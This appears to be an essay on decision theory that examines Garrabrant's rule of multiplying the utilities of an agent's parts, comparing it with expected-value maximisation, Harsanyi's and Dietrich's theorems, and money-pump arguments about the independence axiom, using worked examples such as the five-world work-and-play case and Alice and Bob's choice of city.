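Leisure stops falling at 1/201 of the day, the minimum that the formula w/(w + a) gives. In a 12-hour day, that is about three and a half minutes, compared with the four hours the part would get without trade. Even at only ten times the usual leverage, the part has already lost almost nine tenths of its leisure.

The one part whose world happens to matter most bears the entire loss, while the other parts do very well. If leverage in the unusual world is 10,000, the agent plays all the time in every other world and still does about 98.5% of the good it could do, compared with 67% under the separate split.

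When a world is very improbable, the guaranteed minimum is roughly half its probability. If the unusual world had a probability of one in a billion, the minimum would be little more than one second of play in 80 years. Splitting the unusual world into more detailed ones would lower the guaranteed minimum in each, but not the actual leisure, as long as the weights follow the prior.

Garrabrant says the play part in world 5 comes closest to being exploited in his example, and it still gets a fifth of the time. Given these preferences, he finds it hard to imagine a good argument for playing less than his solution allows. His solution allows almost no play in the unusual world but still meets his criterion, which suggests that the criterion is not a sufficient test of exploitation.

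### Other standards of fair treatment

The proportional share is a stricter standard. Conitzer and colleagues define it for a group of n people deciding several issues at once, where each person's share is 1/n of what that person would get as dictator over all the issues. If the parts have unequal weights, a part's weight replaces 1/n. The core is stricter still, since it covers coalitions as well as single parts.

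By Demski's standard in *Geometric UDT*, no value hypothesis should expect less than an updateful agent would have given it. In the five-world example, this would entitle every play part to a third of the time in its own world. Demski meets this standard by making the updateful policy the disagreement point.

| Standard | Least leisure in world 5 (actual: 1/5) | Least leisure in the unusual world (actual: 1/201) |
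|---|---|---|
| Not zero | More than 0: met | More than 0: met |
| Proportional share | 1/15: met | 1/300: met |
| Core | No coalition gains by leaving: met | No coalition gains by leaving: met |
| No worse than without trade | 1/3: not met | 1/3: not met |

The proportional share and the no-trade standard differ less than the table suggests, because 1/15 of the time in each of five worlds adds up to the same amount as 1/3 of the time in one world. But the play part in world 5 has no use for time in the other four worlds, which make up four fifths of its proportional share. The no-trade standard puts the whole claim where the part can use it. This seems the fairer way to treat a local preference, though it depends on the part having a claim to a third of its own world. Someone who thinks the world-saving part has an equally good claim to spend all its influence on world 5 has no reason to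 accept that.

Other standards from the same research don't protect local parts at all. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a couple, Alice and Bob, choosing a restaurant and then a film, so that Alice can have the dinner she wants and Bob the film he wants. When choices are indivisible, not everyone can always get a proportional share. A weaker standard therefore requires only that each person could reach their share by changing one decision. A play part with no leisure passes this test, because changing the decision in its own world would give it everything it wants. The test suits people with a stake in many decisions, but a guest who goes home after dinner can't be compensated with the choice of film.

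In Garrabrant's example, the play parts in worlds 4 and 5 give up their time so that the play parts in worlds 1 and 2 can have more leisure, and get nothing in return. This doesn't save more worlds, because the total good is the same as under the separate split.

The bargain raises average leisure from 0.33 to 0.46, or to 0.99 in the case with the unusual world. But a local wish to play doesn't involve adding up play across worlds, so we can't use these averages to defend the bargain by saying that a player who didn't yet know which world they were in would welcome it.

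## How does the result differ from maximising expected value?

An agent that maximises expected value adds twice. It adds up each part's utility over all the worlds, using the prior, and then adds up the parts, using their weights. Since a sum depends on units, the agent first needs a common scale. A usual choice is to let each part's utility run from 0 under its worst policy to 1 under its best. In the five-world example, the agent can do at most 15 units of good and have at most 5 units of leisure, so the two utilities are S/15 and L/5. With the original weights, the agent maximises

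(2/3)(S/15) + (1/3)(L/5) = (2S + 3L)/45.

Working full time in world i adds 2i/45 to this score, and playing full time there adds 3/45. Work adds more when 2i is greater than 3, which is true in every world except world 1, so the work shares are (0, 1, 1, 1, 1).

| Policy | Work shares | Good | Leisure | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 14 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Multiplying, nonlocal play | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 2 | 0.67 |
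| Multiplying, local play | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 10 | 2.28 | 0.60 |
| Separate split | 2/3 in every world | 10 | 1.67 | 0.56 |

An agent that maximises expected value spends all its time in a given world on either work or play, unless the two are exactly tied there. If the first minute of work is better than a minute of play, so is every later minute, because neither becomes less valuable as the agent does more of it. The weights only determine which worlds the agent works in and which it plays in. It works in every world if saving the world has a weight above 3/4, and plays in every world if that weight is below 3/8.

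### Why a sum ignores locality

If the wish to play is local, its five parts have utilities that already run from 0 to 1. Their contribution to the weighted sum is

(1/15)(1 − x₁) + … + (1/15)(1 − x₅) = L/15,

which is exactly what the single play part contributed, since (1/3)(L/5) is also L/15. The agent therefore chooses the same policy as before. The parts that want to play in worlds 2 to 5 get nothing, and the leisure in world 1 does nothing for them.

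The same thing happens with any wish and any prior. If the agent splits a wish of weight w by world, the parts contribute wp₁u₁ + … + wpₙuₙ, which equals the unsplit wish's contribution, wE[u]. When an agent multiplies, the two versions differ because splitting the wish means taking the logarithm before averaging over worlds rather than after. A sum involves no logarithm, so the total is the same whether or not play in one world makes up for its absence in another.

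Splitting can change a sum if the agent also changes the units. A part that wants only world 5 saved can get at most 5 units of good, while a part that wants only world 1 saved can get at most 1. If the agent rescales both to run from 0 to 1, the calculation no longer reflects leverage. Work then counts for 2/15 and play for 1/15 in every world, so the agent works all the time in every world. The rescaling alone causes this change, which leaves every play part with nothing.

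### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for adding is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns a group whose members rank lotteries by expected utility, and it makes two assumptions about the group's own preferences. The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, and whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. The second assumption is known as Pareto indifference. From these it follows that the group's utility function has the form

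U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₖuₖ + b,

with fixed numbers a₁ to aₖ and b.

Each lottery gives the members a list of expected utilities, and by Pareto indifference the group's utility depends only on this list. Tossing a coin, fair or biased, to choose between two lotteries averages their lists, weighted by the coin's probabilities. Because the group maximises expected utility, the toss also averages the group's two utilities with the same weights. The group's utility must therefore be a constant plus a fixed multiple of each member's expected utility.

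Pareto indifference alone allows a member's weight to be zero or negative. Dietrich notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) that the weights must be positive if the group has to prefer an option whenever some member prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds conditions that lead to equal weights when utilities are measured over a given menu of options.

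An agent that multiplies satisfies Pareto indifference, since the weighted geometric mean depends only on the parts' expected utilities, but it fails the other assumption. In the five-world example with local play, always working and always playing each give a geometric mean of zero. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the world-saving part gets 7.5 units of good in expectation and each play part gets half of the time in its world, so the geometric mean is positive. The agent therefore prefers the toss to either of its outcomes. An expected utility maximiser can't have this preference, because the average of two numbers is never greater than both.

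According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem also holds approximately when its assumptions, including the Pareto condition, nearly hold. That result still treats everyone as maximising expected utility, so relaxing the Pareto condition slightly would not lead to Garrabrant's rule. Anyone who wants to multiply has to dispute the claim, which the theorem assumes without argument, that a collection of parts should rank lotteries as a single expected-utility maximiser would.

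### The sum that the bargain maximises

The policy chosen by multiplying also maximises a weighted sum, with weights chosen to suit that policy, as the rescaled gains of Bill and Jack illustrated. The same conclusion follows from a complete class theorem, a type of result from statistics that Demski explains in *Complete Class* (2018). The original theorem is about one agent and many possible worlds. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. With finitely many worlds and actions, every admissible policy maximises expected utility for some prior.

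This result depends on being able to mix policies at random. In Demski's illustration with two worlds, one action is worth 2 in both, another is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and a third is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Without mixing, the first action is admissible, because neither of the others is better in both worlds. But no prior recommends it, since one of the others always has an expected utility of at least 5.5. With mixing, the first action is no longer admissible, because tossing a fair coin between the second and third gives an expected utility of 5.5 in each world.

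The theorem is about compromise between several rankings, so the worlds can be replaced by people or by the parts of an agent. Each available policy can be plotted as a point, with one axis for each part's utility. The points form a convex set because the agent can mix policies. If no available policy is better for every part than the chosen one, a flat surface through the chosen policy separates the set from the region of points that would be better for every part. The slope of the surface gives a weight for each part, and no available policy has a higher weighted sum of utilities than the chosen one.

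Demski calls the complete class argument very similar to Harsanyi's theorem. But Harsanyi starts with a group's preferences among all lotteries and derives one set of weights for all of them, while the complete class argument derives weights that fit a single choice from a single set of options.

In the five-world example, we can find such supporting weights by dividing each part's weight by its utility under the chosen policy. This is how fast the logarithm of the geometric mean rises with that utility. The world-saving part has weight 10/15 and utility 10, so its supporting weight is 1/15. The play part in world i has weight 1/15 and utility 1/i, so its supporting weight is i/15. The sum is then

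S/15 + (1/15)(1 − x₁) + (2/15)(1 − x₂) + … + (5/15)(1 − x₅).

Each unit of time in world i adds i/15 to the expected value whether the agent works or plays. The total is therefore (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/15 = 1 under every policy, including always working, always playing and Garrabrant's solution.

Garrabrant's solution maximises this sum, as the theorem requires, but only because every policy does. Changing the weights would not single out his solution, because it divides the agent's time in worlds 2 to 5, and dividing time can maximise a sum only where work and play are tied. That fixes the ratio between the world-saving part's weight and the weight of each of those four play parts. The play part in world 1 could have a higher weight, which would make full-time play the only best choice there, but the other four worlds would remain tied. The agent would need a second rule to choose among the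 tied policies, which is what multiplying already does.

If the wish to play is nonlocal, a sum can do better. On the scale from 0 to 1, any world-saving weight between 1/2 and 3/5 makes (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) the only best policy. An observer who saw only the chosen policy could then describe the agent as adding up its parts' utilities with slightly less weight on saving the world.

### Weights that change with the options

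The supporting weights also depend on what the agent can do. Suppose the leverage in world 5 falls from 5 to 4 and nothing else changes. The parts' preferences stay the same, but under the supporting weights an hour of play in world 5 is now worth 4 units of good instead of 5.

To see why this matters, compare the agent that multiplies with one that adopts the original supporting weights as a permanent utility function.

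| Leverage in world 5 | Leisure there when multiplying | Leisure there with the old supporting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 minutes an hour | The whole hour |
| 5 | 12 minutes an hour | Any amount |
| 6 | About 11 minutes an hour | None |

An agent with a fixed utility function keeps the same exchange rates whatever its options are. An agent that multiplies the utilities of its parts adjusts those rates so that each part keeps a share, so a weighted sum can describe a choice it has already made but can't predict what it will do when its circumstances change.

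Some ways of adding utilities have a similar problem. Suppose the agent that measures utilities from 0 to 1 learns that it is in world 1 or 2 and rescales its utilities to fit its remaining options. It can now do at most 3 units of good and have at most 2 units of leisure. Working full time in world 1 is worth (2/3)(1/3) ≈ 0.22 and playing there is worth (1/3)(1/2) ≈ 0.17, so the agent now works in world 1, where it would have played before. An agent that adds utilities has a fixed utility function only if it keeps the same scale throughout.

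Demski describes the weights as a prior in *Geometric UDT*, where the parts are value hypotheses. A policy that bargaining selects maximises expected utility under what he calls a "fair" prior, which can differ from the agent's "honest" prior. He says that this makes his proposal consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, on which expected utility theory rests, and that Garrabrant's proposal is not consistent with them.

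The five-world example only partly fits this description. The play parts' supporting weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. They add up to 1, so they look like a prior that gives world 5 five times the probability of world 1. But the wish to save the world still has equal weight in all five worlds. If the agent applied the new prior to both wishes, it would multiply the value of work and the value of play in each world by the same number, and the choice between them wouldn't change. So the agent would need one prior for work and another for play. This makes little sense if a prior expresses beliefs, but more sense if it measures how much the agent cares about each world.

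### Is this only expected utility with a logarithm?

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an expected-utility theorist might conclude that Garrabrant has merely chosen a utility function with strongly diminishing returns. On this view, multiplying and adding are two ways of writing down the same preferences. A robot that multiplies its scores will act the same way as one that adds the logarithms of those scores.

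The objection is correct if every part is local. When the agent splits both wishes by world, the logarithm of the geometric mean is

ln G = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ,

where vᵢ = (2/3) ln(i·xᵢ) + (1/3) ln(1 − xᵢ) in the five-world example. This has the form of an ordinary expected utility, with one term for each world and the prior as the weights. An agent with the logarithmic utility function and an agent that bargains both settle on the separate split, so nobody could tell them apart by how they divide their time.

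The agent that multiplies averages differs from the agent with a logarithmic utility function if they can use chance within a world. The first agent averages over chance before it takes logarithms, so it considers a coin toss between working all day and playing all day much better than certain work. The second evaluates each result of the toss separately. One contains no play and the other no work, so both have a utility of minus infinity. The two agents agree only when their policy determines what happens in each world.

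A single nonlocal part causes no difficulty either. Maximising ln E[u] is the same as maximising E[u], since one rises whenever the other does. The objection fails when such a part has to share the policy with others. In Garrabrant's version, with nonlocal good and local leisure, the agent maximises

(2/3) ln E[good] + (1/3) E[ln leisure].

The first logarithm applies to a total over all the worlds, so it doesn't break up into one term for each.

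This affects what the agent chooses. Suppose it does 6 units of good in worlds 1 to 4, as in Garrabrant's solution, and is deciding whether to work 80% or 90% of the time in world 5. Working 90% of the time raises the total good from 10 to 10.5 but halves the leisure in world 5. The change multiplies the product of fifteen numbers, ten of which are the total good, S, by (10.5/10)¹⁰ × ½ ≈ 0.81, so the agent chooses 80%.

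Now suppose it works half the time in world 4 and never in worlds 1 to 3, so that it does only 2 units of good across those four worlds. The same change in world 5 raises the total from 6 to 6.5 and multiplies the product by (6.5/6)¹⁰ × ½ ≈ 1.11, so this time the agent chooses 90%.

No utility function that scores each world separately, logarithmic or otherwise, can produce both choices. When the agent compares 80% with 90%, worlds 1 to 4 are the same on both sides, so their terms cancel. The choice then depends only on the two outcomes in world 5, whatever happens in the other worlds.

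A defender of the objection could reply that the utility function should take the whole list of worlds as input, as Wei Dai's general formulation allows. The agent then maximises ln G, which is a function of the whole list. But this reply works for any ranking of policies, so it no longer explains Garrabrant's solution as a case of diminishing returns. The argument about bargaining between parts would still have to provide the reasons for choosing ln G.

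### Dietrich on groups that learn

Harsanyi's theorem leaves out learning. Dietrich asks how a group should combine its members' preferences if the group must also update on evidence as a rational individual would. He requires the result to be the same whether the members update on new information before combining their preferences or the group updates on it afterwards.

He illustrates this with two gentlemen considering a duel. Either the first is stronger, or the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first gentleman's probabilities for these are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second's are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The average of their utilities is 0.5 if the first wins, −2 if the second wins and 0 if they don't fight. The pair, treated as one agent, should therefore fight only if the odds on the first winning are better than 4 to 1. They then learn that the second doesn't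 have a better weapon.

| Method of combining probabilities | Odds on the first winning if the pair combines, then updates | Odds if each updates, then they combine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 5 to 1: fight | 2.6 to 1: don't fight |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1 | 4.1 to 1: fight | 4.1 to 1: fight |

The geometric mean passes the test because updating doesn't change the odds between the remaining possibilities. The first gentleman's odds are 17 to 1 and the second's are even, so the geometric mean of their odds is √17 ≈ 4.1 both before and after the news. An ordinary average of probabilities doesn't preserve these odds.

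Dietrich proves that, unless there are exactly two possible states, only one family of rules meets his conditions. These rules add up the members' utilities and combine their probabilities by a weighted geometric mean. Besides rational updating, he requires that small changes in the members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump. He also requires Pareto indifference, but only when all the members have the same beliefs, because agreement can rest on conflicting beliefs. For example, before the news, both gentlemen want to fight, each because he expects to win.

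So Dietrich's theorem supports multiplying probabilities and counts against multiplying utilities. He mentions that a group could also combine utilities geometrically, and says it would still be rational but would become "radically non-Paretian". This differs from Garrabrant's rule in the order of the steps. Suppose two equally weighted parts have utilities of (1, 0) under outcome X, (0, 1) under outcome Y and (0.1, 0.1) under outcome Z.

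| Order of steps | A fair coin toss between X and Y | Z for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply within each outcome, then average | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average for each part, then multiply | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Under the first order, the agent picks Z, although both parts would rather toss the coin. Under the second, which is Garrabrant's, it tosses the coin as both parts wish, but it then prefers the toss to both X and Y and so doesn't maximise expected utility. An agent that multiplies utilities has to give up either following its parts' shared preferences or maximising expected utility. Garrabrant's choice seems better for an agent made of parts, since the first order can produce a bargain that every part would like to change.

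Dietrich's theorem doesn't apply directly to local parts. It assumes that each member values an outcome equally in every state, whereas the play part for world 5 values an hour of play only in world 5. We could instead describe each play part as valuing play in every world but being certain that it is in its own world. Then there would be no world that all five play parts consider possible, which the theorem's assumptions also rule out. Harsanyi's theorem still applies, because we can treat each whole policy as a single outcome.

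Describing local parts as certain of their own world connects them with a result about parties who disagree. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell show that when parties have different beliefs, maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities is generally not the best way to serve them. Suppose one party thinks a coin will almost certainly land heads, another thinks it will almost certainly land tails, and each wants the agent's time. Both would gladly agree to give the first party all the time on heads and the second all the time on tails. As *Complete Class* explains, the agent carries out such agreements by raising a party's weight when its predictions come true and lowering it when they fail. If the agent sees world 2, the part that was certain of world 5 loses all its influence. In every world, then, only the local play part and the world-saving part keep any influence.

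Dietrich's requirement about updating bears on the five-world example. An agent that adds with a fixed scale works full time in worlds 4 and 5, and learning that it is in one of them doesn't change that. An agent that multiplies works less there if its parts bargain after learning this than if they bargain before, so it can act consistently only by keeping to its original policy, as an updateless agent does.

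## Does breaking the independence axiom expose the agent to losses?

An agent that multiplies its parts' utilities can prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to getting either one for certain, so it must violate at least one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (2022), Garrabrant accepts this and gives up the independence axiom.

The axiom concerns any three lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above 0 and below 1. An agent satisfies it if

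A ⪯ B exactly when pC + (1 − p)A ⪯ pC + (1 − p)B,

where ⪯ means "is no better than" and pC + (1 − p)A is a lottery that yields C with probability p and A otherwise. C occurs on both sides with the same probability, so according to the axiom it should make no difference to the choice.

Garrabrant replaces this with a weaker standard. An agent is geometrically rational if there is a probability distribution P over utility functions such that

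L ⪯ M exactly when G[E_L(U)] ≤ G[E_M(U)].

E_L(U) is the expected value of the utility function U under lottery L, and G is the geometric mean over the utility functions, weighted by P. The utility functions correspond to the agent's parts and take values in a fixed interval, such as 0 to 1. An expected-utility maximiser is the special case in which a single function has all the weight. Garrabrant uses this definition only to discuss the axiom and doesn't think it is good enough for other purposes.

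The best-known argument for independence is that a trader could take money from anyone who violates it. Johan Gustafsson defends the axiom this way in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He thinks money-pump arguments are compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not quite for continuity, the remaining axiom.

### Alice and Bob

Garrabrant models a married couple as one agent deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered a job in California next week. California would be far better for Bob than either city and about as good as Boston for Alice. They will take the offer if it comes, but they need a plan in case it doesn't.

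Garrabrant gives no figures, but the following utilities fit his description. With equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so we can compare the products instead.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Boston | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| California | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| California if possible, else Atlanta | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.213 |
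| California if possible, else Boston | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.172 |

The last two rows show expected utilities. For example, Alice's 0.26 is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5. Boston beats Atlanta when they are the only two options, but Atlanta is the better fallback once California is likely. This violates the axiom, with California as C.

The reversal happens because the geometric mean responds to proportional changes. Without California, choosing Boston over Atlanta triples Bob's utility. With an 80% chance of California, choosing Boston raises his expected utility by only 5%, from 0.82 to 0.86, while choosing Atlanta instead raises Alice's by 30%. If the probability of an offer is p, Atlanta is the better fallback when −0.01 + 0.28p − 0.27p² is positive, which is true for every p between 1/27 (about 3.7%) and 1.

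If Alice's and Bob's preferences are both local, the reversal disappears. Each person is split into two parts, one for the world with the offer and one for the world without it, weighted in proportion to the prior. The parts in the world with the offer get the same utility under both plans, so their factors cancel. That leaves the comparison between 0.05 and 0.06, and the couple chooses Boston. If either person's preference is nonlocal, Atlanta still wins, though only narrowly if only Alice's is nonlocal. Garrabrant describes the couple's wish for fairness as nonlocal because it takes account of what happens in other worlds.

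### Preferring a coin toss

Suppose there is no job in California, and the couple can use a biased coin to choose between the two cities. If Boston has probability q, the product is

(0.5 − 0.3q) × (0.1 + 0.2q).

This is highest at q = 7/12, where it is about 0.070, compared with 0.06 for Boston and 0.05 for Atlanta. Preferring the toss violates independence. If C is Boston, the axiom says that a couple who prefer Boston to Atlanta must also prefer Boston to any mixture of the two.

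Once the probability of a California offer is above about 21%, Bob no longer needs the coin. His best fallback is Atlanta for certain, because the possible offer already gives him enough chance of a good outcome.

Wei Dai gave an earlier example in which two AI systems consider merging. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples, and each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes what it wants, and 0 otherwise. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other system would refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that gave each goal about an even chance, but an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer such a gamble to pursuing the more likely goal. A reader suggested that the two systems toss a coin first and then build an ordinary expected-utility maximiser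 with the winner's goal. This would work because the successor would not want to toss again.

The toss does not change Alice and Bob's preferences. If they are updateful and the coin lands on Boston, they want to toss again, because they value Boston at 0.06 and a new toss at 0.070. They also want to toss again if it lands on Atlanta. Even if each toss lowered both their utilities by 0.001, they would choose another one whatever the result. One of Garrabrant's commenters objected that randomising one's own actions makes no sense, because it means refusing to update on the coin once it has landed. An updateless couple knows the result but does refuse to let it change the plan. The couple moves to the city the coin selected because tossing once and following the result was the best policy.

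### How the money pump works

Suppose the couple has an 80% chance of California and currently plans to move to Boston if no offer comes. A trader charges a fee for each change of plan, which lowers Alice's and Bob's utilities by 0.01 each.

1. Before the news, the trader offers to change the fallback to Atlanta. With the fee, the product would be 0.25 × 0.81 ≈ 0.203 instead of 0.172, so the couple pays.
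2. The job offer doesn't come. An updateful couple now leaves California out of its calculations.
3. The trader offers to change Atlanta back to Boston for a second fee. Staying with Atlanta would give 0.49 × 0.09 ≈ 0.044, and paying for Boston would give 0.18 × 0.28 ≈ 0.050, so the couple pays again.

The couple is moving to Boston, as it originally planned, but has paid two fees. If the job offer had come, it would have paid one fee and moved to California, as it would have done anyway. It is therefore worse off in both worlds than if it had refused to trade. In Garrabrant's simpler version, the couple chooses Atlanta as its fallback for free, and the trader later tries to charge it a penny to switch to Boston.

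An updateless couple compares complete plans at the start.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.172 |
| Pay for Atlanta, then keep it | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.203 |
| Pay for Atlanta, then pay for Boston | 0.188 | 0.848 | 0.159 |

The agent chooses the second plan and refuses to pay for Boston when the job offer doesn't come. It still pays one fee, but gets a plan it prefers.

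An updateful couple can protect itself by thinking ahead. It knows that it would pay for Boston later, so it refuses the first trade and keeps 0.172 rather than ending up with 0.159. This avoids the sure loss, but the couple still can't get the plan it ranks highest. Each partner would give up almost 0.04 to sign a binding lease in Atlanta before the news. Gustafsson lists foresight and resoluteness (sticking to a plan) among the usual objections to money-pump arguments.

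The form of the axiom also matters. Gustafsson shows in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that different versions of independence need different assumptions to support them. The trader can charge Alice and Bob twice because both of their preferences are strict. If they were indifferent between the cities after the news, they wouldn't pay to switch.

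Kendiukhov (2026), in *On The Independence Axiom*, bases his case against the axiom on Peter Hammond's 1988 derivation of independence from two conditions. The first is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent carries out the plans it makes. The second is consequentialism in the decision-theoretic sense, which means that the agent's choice at any point depends only on what is still possible. Kendiukhov points out that the trader can pump the agent only if it abandons its plan. An agent that gives up consequentialism but keeps dynamic consistency, as an updateless agent does, can therefore violate independence without being pumped.

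A sequel, *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, generalises the point to any agent that foresees a finite series of offers, picks the best complete plan and follows it. If a plan left Alice and Bob both worse off in every world than refusing every offer, it would lower both expected utilities and therefore the product, so the couple would not choose it. This guarantee doesn't cover offers the couple failed to foresee.

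### Is it really the couple's preference?

A commenter on Kendiukhov's essay summarizes Gustafsson's case against resoluteness. When the time comes to act, a resolute agent either acts against its preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed them, in which case resoluteness doesn't defend its original preferences. Kendiukhov replies that a preference about a whole course of events needn't change as events unfold. The updateless couple preferred "California if possible, else Atlanta" before the news and still prefers it afterwards. It prefers Boston only in a different situation, where California was never likely.

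Another commenter objected that in the actual world Bob still wants to live in Boston. If he has promised Alice Atlanta, he has a new reason to go there, since breaking the promise would upset her, but he would still be happier in Boston. Garrabrant replied that he was describing the couple's preferences, not Bob's, and asked why Bob can have preferences if a couple can't. This is a good reply if Bob is also made of parts with conflicting wishes. But someone who sees a person as one agent and a couple as two can accept everything in the example without agreeing that any single agent prefers Atlanta.

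The same commenter says that the couple has only a decision procedure because, by Harsanyi's theorem, only the weighted sum produces genuine group preferences. On this view, Garrabrant should use an established name for his rule, such as Nash bargaining or the proportional-fair rule, so that readers don't mistake it for a rival theory of rationality. Garrabrant rejects the theorem's assumption about how groups rank lotteries, so the theorem can't settle the dispute. The advice about names is reasonable, but a trader could make the same profit from an updateful couple whether its ranking was a preference or a procedure.

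The commenter's third suggestion is a side payment, in which Bob promises to compensate Alice if they end up in Boston. Whether this helps depends on how efficiently he can compensate her. Boston gives Bob 0.2 more than Atlanta and Alice 0.3 less. If each unit of utility that Bob gives up is worth one unit to Alice, he can't compensate her and still gain. If it is worth two, he can give up 0.16, leaving Alice with 0.52 and himself with 0.14, so both do better than in Atlanta. Garrabrant agrees that a couple who could make any payments they liked at a fixed exchange rate should maximise the sum of their utilities at that rate and then divide the gains. At two to one, the totals in Alice's units are 0.7 for Atlanta and 0.8 for Boston, so they should choose Boston whatever the chance of California, and the reversal disappears. Garrabrant made the example a decision about where to spend a lifetime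 so that compensation would be hard to arrange, and it is impossible between parts local to different worlds.

### Can the outcomes be described differently?

Some critics think the couple can behave as it does without violating independence. One proposal gives the couple a single utility function that depends on whether the job offer came. This function could rank Atlanta above Boston in worlds without an offer, and the couple would then maximise expected utility in the ordinary way.

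This fits the couple's plan, but not its behaviour when there was never a job in California. In that case no offer comes either, yet the couple chooses Boston. To fit both choices, the utility function must depend on how likely the offer was, since the couple falls back on Boston if the chance was 3% and on Atlanta if it was 5%. The commenter who made the proposal finds this kind of dependence strange, because he thinks agents should care about events and not about their own beliefs.

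A defender of the axiom could accept the strangeness of treating "Boston after an 80% chance of California" and "Boston with no chance of California" as different outcomes. The couple would then have no single preference between Boston and Atlanta to reverse. Kendiukhov objects that if outcomes can include anything, the axiom rules out no behaviour.

Some philosophers therefore limit how we may redescribe outcomes. Schwarz discusses John Broome's rule that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson proposes a similar rule. Schwarz disagrees with both, because an agent might irrationally prefer one outcome to another, choose it and even pay for it, and the two outcomes would still have the same utility under these rules.

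Under Broome's rule, the two versions of Boston are different outcomes only if it is rational for the couple to care that Bob had an 80% chance of the life he wanted. If it is rational, the couple satisfies the axiom; otherwise, the couple violates it and is irrational. Redescribing the outcomes therefore doesn't avoid the disagreement about fairness between worlds.

### Why should another world matter?

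Wei Dai questioned the independence axiom in *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), shortly before he proposed updateless decision theory. He thought the axiom made sense for uncertainty about which possible world is actual, because if only one is, what happens in the others shouldn't affect what an agent prefers in that one. But he thought it failed for indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when one is within a world.

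In his example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. If only one vaccine works and you don't know which, you should press C, since your counterpart will do the same.

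This is hard to model in expected utility theory as a gamble over which person you are. "I get vaccine A" has no fixed utility, because its value depends on what the other person gets. If the outcome is defined as what both people get, it is the same whichever person you are, so the probability of being the original doesn't affect the evaluation.

Vladimir Nesov replied that the problem isn't limited to indexical uncertainty, because possible worlds can trade with each other. An example in the discussion has two equally likely worlds, with agent A in one and agent B in the other. Each agent can produce either 3 units of what it wants or 5 units of what the other wants. Each expects 1.5 units if both work for themselves and 2.5 if both work for the other.

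Adding the two agents' expected utilities, instead of multiplying them, also favours this trade, by 5 to 3. Because this ranking of policies is an ordinary sum, it satisfies independence. A can seem to violate the axiom if we look only at A's world, because A is acting for the sake of a world that doesn't exist. One reader of Kendiukhov's essay similarly points out that updateless decision theory in general still uses a utility function to choose a policy. Alice and Bob depart further from expected utility, because their ranking of whole policies violates independence.

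So Dai and Nesov give reasons for letting one world affect a choice in another, but not for multiplying utilities. The vaccine example also has an advantage over the couple's because both people in it exist. Someone who thinks only one world is real can press C and still see no reason why Bob should go to Atlanta because of a job he didn't get. That position is harder to hold for someone who thinks probabilities measure how much an agent cares about each world, because the agent then cares about the California world too.

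### Gustafsson's objection

A bad sequence of choices can also cost an agent something without any trader. Gustafsson (2022), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, demonstrates this for a view in ethics that is close to Garrabrant's rule. Prioritarianism holds that benefits matter more the worse off the people who receive them are. The ex-ante version takes each person's expected well-being, applies a function f with diminishing returns, and adds up the results:

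f(E[v₁]) + f(E[v₂]) + … + f(E[vₙ]).

If f is the logarithm, the ex-ante version ranks prospects exactly as the product of expected utilities does. The ex-post version applies f to the well-being in each final outcome and then takes the expectation, so it can reject a prospect that gives everyone higher expected well-being than the alternative. The ex-ante version never does this in a single choice, which has seemed a strong point in its favour.

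Gustafsson shows that breaking the independence axiom can still expose an agent to losses over several choices. In an example that fits his case, someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent then chooses between an equal and an unequal option.

| Coin | Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Equal | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Heads | Unequal | 14 | 7 | 98 |
| Tails | Equal | 10 | 10 | 100 |
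| Tails | Unequal | 7 | 14 | 98 |

An updateful agent that multiplies always chooses the equal option, so before the toss both people expect 10. Both would expect 10.5 if it always chose the unequal option, so both have reason to reject the agent's plan. Gustafsson's proof works for every function f with diminishing returns.

Choosing a whole policy avoids this outcome. The product is 10.5 × 10.5 = 110.25 if the agent always chooses the unequal option, 100 if it always chooses the equal one, and 8.5 × 12 = 102 if it chooses the unequal option on only one side of the coin. An updateless agent therefore always chooses the unequal option. Gustafsson raises two objections to a view of this kind, resolute ex-ante prioritarianism, which judges plans from one privileged point in time.

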